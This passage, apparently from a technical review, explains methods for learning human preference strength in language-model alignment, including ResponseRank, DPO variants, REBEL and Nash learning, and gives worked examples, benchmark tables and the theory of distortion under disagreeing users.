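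ResponseRank then ends each ranking with an artificial comparison whose reward gap is fixed at zero. Every real comparison ranks above it, so training pushes the preferred answer's reward above the other's. The reward model therefore learns which answer people preferred as well as how strongly they preferred it.

The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The model builds the ranking from the top down. At each step, the probability that a comparison comes next is its exp(gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over everything not yet ranked, including the anchor, which has a gap of 0 and so contributes exp(0) = 1. Training maximizes the probability of the observed ranking.

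Suppose an annotator makes one quick choice and one slow choice, and the reward model assigns them gaps of 2 and 1. The probability of the observed ranking is

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49,

so the loss is 0.72. If the model instead assigns a gap of 1 to the quick choice and 2 to the slow one, the probability falls to 0.22 and the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which choice was quicker.

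If a group contains only one comparison, its probability is exp(gap) / (exp(gap) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with ones that don't.

ResponseRank also compares the sizes of improvements on different prompts, which ordinary comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't do. In principle, this is enough to recover cardinal utility. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that a complete ranking of utility differences determines utility, except for the choice of zero and unit, if the set of options is rich enough. The proof applies only if the signal ranks the differences correctly.

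### Tests with simulated strength signals

The team first tested the method on 50 simulated comparisons at a time, with five groups that responded at different speeds. The team measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned utility gaps, ignoring which option was better. A correlation of 0 means the learned sizes contain no information about the true ones, and 1 means they are exactly proportional.

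| How the team simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Grouping was essential, because ranking everyone's times together did worse than ignoring the times. ResponseRank's advantage was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where the times were noisiest. In that model, average time is clearly related to preference strength, but the time of a single decision varies a lot around the average.

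Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether better reward gaps improve behavior. They trained agents in four simulated environments, three with robots and one with highway traffic, using the true difference in reward as the strength signal. Agents trained with ResponseRank finished with a higher average reward in three environments and a lower one in the fourth. With only five runs per environment, most of these differences were within the margin of error. They did not train a language model with a ResponseRank reward model.

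### Results on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers labeled by 227 crowdworkers. Four people judged each pair, and each reported a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. The dataset records how long they took. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, the team trained on one randomly chosen person's preference for each pair. They added a ranking based on response time, that person's stated strength of preference or the agreement among all four people.

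They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated each experiment 30 times with different data splits. The table shows average scores on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Agreement | 55.6 | 80.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
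| Random rankings | 47.7 | 76.3 |

Using annotator agreement as a sign of preference strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Using annotators' stated preference strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did no better than random rankings, and both scored about 5 points lower than using no strength signal.

The team suggests that response time failed because of how MultiPref collected it. The recorded time covers the whole task, in which annotators also rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices. Response time also depended on text length. For a typical annotator, its correlation was 0.47 with length but only −0.08 with agreement. Grouping comparisons by length as well as by annotator weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Response times might work better in a task where people only choose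 an answer, but this remains untested for language models.

For stated strength, Kaufmann and colleagues point to the coarse labels. With only two levels, a ranking can usually contain just one clear and one slight preference. Annotators reported more slight preferences than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired and contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The team adds that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy.

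### What agreement measures

The agreement score is not a simple count of votes. It adds 1 for each clear preference for one answer and 0.5 for each slight preference, subtracts the same amounts for preferences the other way, and divides by the number of annotators. Very different opinions can therefore receive the same score:

| Four annotators' judgments | Agreement score |
|---|---|
| Four slightly prefer A | 0.5 |
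| Three clearly prefer A, one clearly prefers B | 0.5 |
| Two clearly prefer A, two call it a tie | 0.5 |

In the first row, everyone chooses A although nobody cares much. In the second, people care more but disagree, and one person's strong preference for B lowers the score. A high score requires both agreement and clear preferences, but a preference can be clear without being important. If all four annotators clearly prefer a correctly spelled answer, the comparison scores 1. If two clearly prefer the safe medical answer and the other two miss the wrong dose and call it a tie, the comparison scores 0.5. ResponseRank would then train the reward model to give the spelling correction a larger reward gap than the medical correction.

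Agreement may instead help reward models by identifying unreliable labels. When annotators split three to one on a pair of responses, a randomly chosen label has a 25% chance of contradicting the majority. ResponseRank places such a pair low in the ranking, which limits how much a misleading label can distort the rewards. This would improve accuracy even if agreement were unrelated to how much people cared. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model puts the best answer first, so the 3-point gain is consistent with both explanations.

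Some evidence suggests that annotator agreement also improves the size of reward gaps. Much of the gain came from the safety, mathematics and "Ties" categories. In "Ties", several answers are equally correct, and a good reward model should score them close together. Improvement on "Ties" would help a developer avoid exaggerating trivial differences, but it doesn't establish that large gaps correspond to strong preferences.

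ResponseRank's gain depends on both its ranking loss and accurate agreement data. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead converted the same agreement scores into soft labels for the Bradley–Terry loss, RewardBench 2 scores rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. ResponseRank fell below the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when they randomly shuffled half of the agreement scores among the comparisons.

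Agreement also costs more to measure than response time, because several people have to judge every pair. ResponseRank matched the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four annotations instead of one. Labeling 70 pairs this way takes 280 annotations, while the ordinary method takes 100 annotations for 100 pairs. Developers who already collect several judgments per pair would benefit from needing fewer pairs. Others would have to weigh that saving against the benefit of labeling more pairs, and the experiments did not compare the two at equal cost.

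## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known alternative to RLHF. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Researchers have proposed many variants. Several use the same binary choices as DPO and change only the loss, while others need different information, such as another model's score for each answer.

| Method | Information used | Assumption about strength |
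|---|---|---|
| DPO | Choices between two answers | Conflicting choices reveal it, as in RLHF |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | Same as DPO | Every choice has the same target gap |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | Same as DPO | Every choice has the same margin |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | A good or bad label for each answer | Only the line between good and bad matters |
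| DPO with an offset | Choices plus a score for each answer | The margin grows with the score difference |
| REBEL | Pairs of answers plus a score for each | The reward gap equals the score difference |

### From the RLHF solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem, π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) / Z(x), and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

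The last term cancels in the gap between two answers, which then depends only on how far training has shifted their probabilities:

g = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))].

DPO puts g in place of the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−g)).

The quantity β × log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward because it is computed from the AI model's own probabilities rather than by a separate reward model. If β is 0.5 and training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 20%, the answer's implicit reward is 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35.

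As in reward model training, a pair loses influence once the model separates the two answers well. The pair's weight in each update is 1 / (1 + exp(g)), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 when g reaches 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

DPO, like a reward model, infers preference strength from conflicting choices. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof requires the choices to conflict enough that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

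### IPO and one-sided choices

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, so there are no conflicting labels to limit the gap DPO creates between the probabilities of the two answers. The DPO loss for such a pair is lowest when the rejected answer has a probability of zero, however large β is. A preference that 80% of people share looks unanimous in the data if the developer asked only one person.

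Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because reward models fit their data imperfectly, which keeps reward gaps finite and so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO drops the reward model and loses this protection. In a small simulation with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO learned to always give the answer that had won both its comparisons, at every β tested.

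Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. Apart from a constant factor,

loss = (g − 0.5)².

Each label pulls the implicit gap between the chosen and rejected responses toward 0.5. If a share p of people choose A over B, their labels pull A's gap over B toward 0.5 and the rest pull it toward −0.5, so the loss is lowest at the average, p − 0.5.

| Share choosing A | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
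|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.38 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.48 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 0.50 |

When the share of annotators who prefer an answer rises from 98% to 99%, IPO gives the change the same weight as a rise from 50% to 51%. Under DPO, the first rise adds 0.70 to the reward gap between the two answers and the second adds 0.04. This makes IPO more stable, but it measures preference intensity no better than DPO does. IPO maximizes how often the model's answers are preferred, so correcting a spelling error and correcting a wrong drug dose can each raise that rate by at most 0.5.

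The fixed target also limits how much training can change the model. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 150. If the starting model was 1,000 times more likely to give the rejected answer, the trained model is still about 7 times more likely to give it, even with an IPO loss of zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result. The KL penalty in RLHF can have the same effect.

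### SimPO and KTO

SimPO drops the starting model from the loss. It uses L, the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), and a constant margin γ:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(β × L_chosen − β × L_rejected − γ))).

Averaging stops an answer's length from affecting its reward directly. The margin requires a wider gap than DPO does, but it is the same for every pair, so it adds no information about preference strength. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the method moved Google's Gemma-2-9B-it model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

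KTO doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. People label single answers as good or bad, and the loss for an answer with implicit reward r is

good answer: λ_good / (1 + exp(r − z))

bad answer: λ_bad / (1 + exp(z − r)).

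Here z is β times an estimate of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the developer chooses the weights λ. Training pushes good answers above z and bad ones below it.

Good-or-bad labels, which KTO trains on, can record a difference in strength that a choice between two answers misses. For example, people may label an answer good whether or not it has a spelling error, but label safe medical advice good and dangerous advice bad. KTO would then separate the safe advice from the dangerous advice and leave the two spellings close together, whereas DPO, which trains on choices between two answers, would treat both pairs alike. But KTO cannot represent differences within a label, so it treats a clumsy answer and a dangerous one the same if people label both bad.

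Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat methods that train on preference pairs in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

### Gaps supplied by a scoring model

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, build a margin into DPO:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(g − Δ))).

The offset Δ grows with the difference between the two answers' scores, which can come from people or from a program such as a toxicity classifier. In the main experiments, Δ was the logarithm of that difference. On a seven-point quality scale, a difference of one point gives an offset of 0, which makes the loss the same as in ordinary DPO, and a difference of six gives 1.8. Differences smaller than one give a negative offset, so the model can favor the better answer by less than in DPO and still reach the same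 loss.

REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, uses a squared error and takes its target from a reward model:

loss = (g − (r_A − r_B))².

CDPO uses this loss with stated amounts of money. REBEL also works in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and g measures the change since the start of the round.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has raised the chosen answer's probability from 10% to 20% and lowered the rejected answer's from 10% to 5%. The implicit gap is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. The table shows each loss when a scoring model's scores for the two answers differ by 2 points and when they differ by 0.2. The offset is the score difference itself.

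| Loss | Scores differ by 2 | Scores differ by 0.2 | Gap at which training on this pair stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.41, gap widens | 0.41, gap widens | None |
| IPO | 0.04, gap narrows | 0.04, gap narrows | 0.5 |
| Offset | 1.55, gap widens | 0.48, gap widens | None |
| REBEL | 1.71, gap widens | 0.24, gap narrows | 2 or 0.2 |

Only the last two losses respond to the scores, and only REBEL stops a slight preference from growing into a large gap.

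Amini and colleagues found the clearest benefit from offsets when data were scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 training prompts, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 prompts, the two methods' results were much closer. They also tested offsets based on human quality scores for summaries. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries over the DPO model's in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on how randomly the models sampled their words. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

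### Whether estimated gaps add anything

One objection to these methods is that they are circular. If the reward model learned from people's choices, the gaps between its scores are calculated from those choices and contain no new human information. The gaps also inherit the choices' flaws. If the reward model gives similar gaps to a spelling correction and a medical one, an offset or REBEL loss will pass those gaps on to the AI model.

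The objection is correct that a reward model adds no information beyond the choices it was trained on, but it can still make better use of them than a loss that treats each label separately. If one labeler picks the worse answer by mistake, DPO trains toward the mistake. A reward model that has learned from thousands of similar pairs may score the other answer higher. RLHF already benefits from this pooling, and estimated gaps restore that benefit to direct training, which lost it by dropping the reward model.

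Gao and colleagues ran the best test, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models on human preference data and had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries with ones people had written. "Iterative DPO" generates new pairs of summaries as REBEL does, but uses only the reward model's ranking of each pair.

| Method | Training signal | Wins, 1.4 billion parameters | Wins, 2.8 billion parameters |
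|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Human choices between existing summaries | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model's choices between new summaries | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | Reward model's scores for new summaries | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL | Reward model's gaps between new summaries | 55.1% | 70.2% |

REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7 to 8 points with the same reward model, although the reward gaps it trained on contained no extra human judgments. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since results vary by only 1 or 2 points between training runs. Some of the lead may come from REBEL's squared-error loss.

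The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training used the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons and DPO 44.9% after a correction for length, but 41.8% and 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. One likely reason is that the best and worst of five answers usually differ a lot, so knowing the exact gap adds little. Two random summaries, by contrast, are often nearly equal, yet iterative DPO treats the slightly better one as a clear winner.

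### Strength from an AI judge

A scoring model can also add information from outside the preference data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models* (2025), have a language model write five answers to each prompt and compare them in pairs, replying only "A" or "B". Their method, PSO, averages the probability of that reply over both orders of presentation and uses the result as a soft label in the DPO loss. A judgment made with 80% confidence therefore has a target gap of 1.4 instead of an unlimited one.

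They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Judge's choices, DPO loss | 41.7% | 2,275 |
| Judge's raw probabilities | 35.7% | 2,050 |
| Judge's adjusted probabilities (PSO) | 43.7% | 1,993 |

Most of the improvement came from the judge's choices. Adding strength raised the win rate by only 2 more points, though it also made the answers 12% shorter. Using the raw probabilities worked worse than using no strength information. Zhai and colleagues considered them too cautious and rescaled them from a range of 50–100% to a narrower one with a higher minimum. If the minimum is 80%, a confidence of 60% becomes 84%. The developer chooses that minimum, so the size of the target gaps depends partly on a setting that isn't based on human preferences.

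The probabilities measure the judge's confidence. Zhai and colleagues show that more confident judgments agree with human labels more often, so confidence is a sensible guide to which labels to trust, though, like choice rates, it is a poor measure of how much anyone cares.

### Margins that allow for uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, takes strength from human grades and also estimates how noisy the feedback on each prompt is. Its main loss is

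loss = log(1 + exp(−(g − m) / q)),

where m is a margin proportional to the grade and q is a scale learned for the prompt. Suppose the margin is 2 and the model has reached a gap of 1. Doubling q from 1 to 2 cuts the pressure to widen the gap from 0.73 to 0.31, so training pushes less hard on prompts with uncertain feedback.

A larger scale means less sharp choices, and the scale is just as hard to measure as sharpness. Most prompts have only one pair of answers, which isn't enough to determine a separate scale for each prompt. The team therefore trained five preliminary models, each with a fifth of the prompts held out, and measured how far their gaps on the held-out prompts fell short of the margins. It then trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. The team acknowledges that q may reflect the preliminary models' errors as well as people's uncertainty.

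The strongest version also divides each answer's log probability ratio by the answer's length. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred each method's answers to DPO's on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with each method starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Margin | Corrected for length | Learned scale | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset DPO | No | No | 52.8% |
| Proportional to grade | No | No | 54.8% |
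| Proportional to grade | No | Yes | 55.8% |
| Proportional to grade | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| Same for every pair (SimPO) | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| Proportional to grade | Yes | Yes | 65.3% |

The full method also did best on AlpacaEval, with a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. GPT-4.1 judged that test, so the improvement doesn't depend on one reward model's scores.

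These results are promising for the combination but are weaker evidence about preference strength. SimPO, which ignores the grades, beat every method that used them except the full one. The main comparisons also lack a version with the length correction and the learned scale but no grades, which would show how much the grades contribute. Each method had a single training run, and the team did not retune every baseline thoroughly. One baseline, which adjusts β during training, won only 9% of its comparisons with DPO and wrote answers more than twice as long. The five preliminary models also require extra compute, and DPO was not given more training to compensate.

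### Direct training compared with online reinforcement learning

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, while online methods such as PPO keep generating new ones and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO did at least as well as PPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO also uses less memory because it needs only the model in training and the starting model, while PPO also needs a reward model and a model that predicts future reward.

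Online training has a theoretical advantage when the data are narrow. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a proof that methods like DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the dataset covers the answers that any candidate model might give. Online methods need the dataset to cover only the best model's answers. DPO gets no direct signal about an answer missing from its dataset, whereas an online method can generate that answer and have the reward model score it.

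The summarization results fit this account. PPO beat DPO by 9 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger, and iterative DPO beat DPO by about half that margin or more. New answers therefore help even when training uses only choices. The larger DPO model had almost the same average reward as the PPO model, 2.40 against 2.37, but moved more than twice as far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 64 against 27. This is consistent with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' warning that DPO weakens the KL penalty. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the REINFORCE model, which was trained online, also far outscored the DPO models.

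Online training can lose its advantage when the reward model is poor. Zhai and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a very small model, on human preferences about general assistance and also tested it on baking and academic questions. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model to one trained only on example answers.

| Method | General assistance | Baking | Academic life |
|---|---|---|---|
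| DPO | 59% | 31% | 43% |
| IPO | 67% | 37% | 51% |
| RLHF | 57% | 33% | 46% |
| Judge's choices, DPO loss | 63% | 43% | 47% |
| PSO | 73% | 75% | 70% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that online methods consistently beat offline ones on the unfamiliar topics, but IPO beat RLHF on all three. They attribute RLHF's weak results to a reward model that gave high scores to some bad answers on topics it hadn't seen. PSO used the language model itself as the judge instead of a separate reward model. On baking, it beat a DPO loss with the same kind of judge by 32 points, far more than the 2 points it gained with Llama.

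## Training for people who disagree

Like RLHF, DPO and most of its variants fit one set of reward gaps to everyone's labels. When users want different things, pooling their choices also determines how much each person's preference counts.

Suppose that, on a shared utility scale, 60% of users prefer answer A by 0.2 units and the other 40% prefer answer B by 0.9. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24. The choice sharpness, s, determines which answer wins more comparisons.

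| Choice sharpness s | A's supporters choose A | B's supporters choose B | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 71% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 98.9% | 44% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.99% | 53% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 60% |

When s is 1, the logistic curve is almost straight over this range, so each group shifts the win rate roughly in proportion to how much it cares. When s is 10, B's supporters already choose B almost every time, so caring more can hardly make them choose it more often. A takes the lead when s reaches about 8. Noisy choices therefore preserve some information about how much people care, which is awkward for developers because careful labelers who rarely contradict themselves reveal the least.

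### The best guarantee any method can give

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility delivered. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, all users share the same s, and each user gives one anonymous comparison. The number of users grows without limit, so sampling error vanishes.

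If each group in the opening example values its less preferred answer at 0, A is worth 0.12 on average and B 0.36. A method that always gives A therefore delivers a third of what it could, a ratio of 3. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 once s is above about 4.

The proof constructs a population whose choices contain no useful information. Suppose s is 10, and 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority rejects it only 52.5% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other answers, so those comparisons split evenly too. Every comparison is therefore 50/50, even though A's average utility is five times that of any other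 answer. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always miss A.

The factor of five arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.01 moves a person's choice rate by 2.5 percentage points and a preference of 1 moves it by 50, so the weaker preference has five times as much influence per unit of utility.

How bad this is in practice depends on how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If users pick their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.3, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

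The limit also applies only when each user gives a single anonymous choice. A second choice from the same person would help identify the 4.8% who choose A every time. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that response times can also overcome the limit and, with enough data, identify the option with the highest average utility. That result requires informative response times, which the MultiPref experiments did not find for chatbot answers.

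### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the bound above. At s = 4.6, the distortion is at most 5.5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in s. The numbers below follow the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, with s = 10.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
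| Utility for 99.9% of users | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.1% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The starting model gives A and B half the time each, and C almost never. Raising C's probability by a useful amount would exceed the KL limit, so training can only shift probability between A and B.

Most of the comparisons, however, involve C, perhaps because a stronger model wrote many of the sample answers. A beats C in 0.06% of comparisons and B beats C in 0.10%. B does better because its few supporters choose it almost every time, while the majority, who only mildly like A, rarely choose it over C. If comparisons with C are 2,000 times as common as comparisons of A with B, the reward model fits the common ones and scores B above A, even though users choose A over B 73% of the time.

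Reinforcement learning then moves nearly all the probability from A to B, and users get a hundredth of the average utility they could have had. At s = 20, the same construction can reduce average utility by a factor of several million. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, so it has the same problem.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) makes this result less damning by tracing the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. When the two match, RLHF that also caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to s, like the best possible method. When they differ, the loss grows with the logarithm of the mismatch, which the paper's plain-language summary calls relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who sample both answers from the model they are about to train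 are close to the matched case, but those who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers may not be.

### Nash learning as a game between two models

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, drops the single score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes its first step, which is to train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how often people choose one over the other. Training then becomes a game between two policies, where a policy is a model's set of probabilities for its possible answers. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the preference model estimates which answer people would choose. The method looks for the policy π that maximizes

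the lowest value of P(π beats π′) over all rival policies π′.

Both players have the same options, so the best win rate either can guarantee is 50%. No rival can beat the solution more than half the time. Game theorists call this solution a Nash equilibrium.

For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that selects a set of probabilities instead of one winner. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. The rule differs most from ordinary voting when majorities form a cycle, as they do here:

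| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Suppose each user ranks three answers consistently, but 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no assignment of a single reward to each answer can reproduce them. RLHF ranks B first because it has the highest average win rate, at 55% against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. But a model that always answered A would beat one that always answered B 65% of the time. The maximal lottery instead answers A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%, and any rival choosing among these answers wins half its comparisons against that mixture.

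According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), such cycles are common in both pooled human judgments and those of AI models. If a model chooses randomly among the answers, two people who ask the same question can get different replies. This matters little when they ask for a poem, but it matters a great deal when they ask about a drug dose.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL limit and however developers sampled the comparisons. Its solution wins at least half its comparisons against every policy the limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. Weak preferences have at most about s/2 times as much influence per unit of utility as strong ones, so the solution must deliver at least about 2/s of that best policy's average utility. In the three-answer example, A wins 73% of direct comparisons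 with B, so Nash learning chooses A.

The guarantee does not protect every minority with strong preferences. In the opening example with s = 10, A wins 53% of comparisons, so without a KL penalty Nash learning always gives A, just as RLHF does. Users then get a third of the highest possible average utility, and this factor of 3 is within the bound of 5.

### Self-play training and its results

Developers can't solve the game directly for all possible texts, so they let a model play against itself. Rosset and colleagues proposed one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, in 2024. An answer's reward is its average win rate against the current model's own answers. With this reward, the update has the same form as the RLHF solution.

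Suppose a model starts by giving the three answers in the cycle equally often. B has the highest win rate, so its probability rises first. As B becomes more common, A wins more often because it beats B, and as A spreads, C wins more often. The model keeps cycling through the answers, but the average of its policies over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues proved that with a KL penalty in the game, the latest policy can converge without averaging.

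*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical version on two small language models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4o wrote a sixth, then scored all six from 0 to 6. The team paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored at least 2 points lower, accepting a 1-point gap when the model's answer beat GPT-4o's. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss. The table shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, with average answer lengths in characters.

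| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Length | Mistral 7B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| DPO on existing answers | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| Nash, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| Nash, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| Nash, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

The gains are large, but they are little evidence of how well the method handles disagreement. The only preferences in the experiment came from GPT-4o's scores, which put the six answers in a single order and so could not represent a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of DPO that keeps generating new answers. The improvement may come from those new answers, as it did in the summarization experiments with iterative DPO. Their own online DPO run can't be used to test this, because it had little tuning and finished below the untrained model.

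GPT-4o was also the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and the team ran each configuration once. When Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, the smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain. Varying the minimum score gap for a pair from 1 to 5 points changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points.

Tsai and colleagues also cite two results from the public AlpacaEval setup, which are not comparable with their own. INPO, a Nash method that uses a real pairwise preference model, reached 42.6% starting from a Llama-3-8B model. SimPO, which does not use a game, reached 44.7% starting from the Instruct version. The starting models differ, so the two methods can't be firmly compared, but Nash learning has no obvious lead on ordinary benchmarks.

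### Flaws in a pooled reward

Others keep the reward model and try to fix how it combines people's opinions. They object partly to the Borda count, which scores an answer by its average win rate, so the result depends on which other answers people compared it with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which, even with unlimited data, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

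The Borda count can also favor answers that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2's utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each alternative, so DPO ranks them first even though they have the lowest average utility. The third group's mild preference outweighs the strong preferences of the other two.

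A reward model can even contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests training methods against axioms, the minimum standards that theorists set for voting rules. One axiom requires that an answer everyone prefers to another rank above it. A Bradley–Terry model meets this standard if it gives every answer a separate score, but can fail if it computes scores from a fixed list of features. The same feature weights then have to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall may rank the unanimous pair wrongly. Ge and colleagues design alternative rules with stronger guarantees. Their theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common in large reward models, which also learn their own features.

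Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. Halpern and colleagues equate this with another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which scores an answer by how many rivals it beats. A 51% win therefore counts the same as a 99% win, and training loses even the information about preference strength that noisy choices contain.

### Estimating average utility despite disagreement

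*The Sign Estimator* gives another account of why RLHF neglects strong preferences. For one standard distribution of comparisons, the learned reward is an average of people's utilities, weighted by how unpredictable each person's choices are. Someone who picks an option half the time has a choice variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0099 for someone who picks it 99% of the time, so the undecided person gets roughly 25 times the weight.

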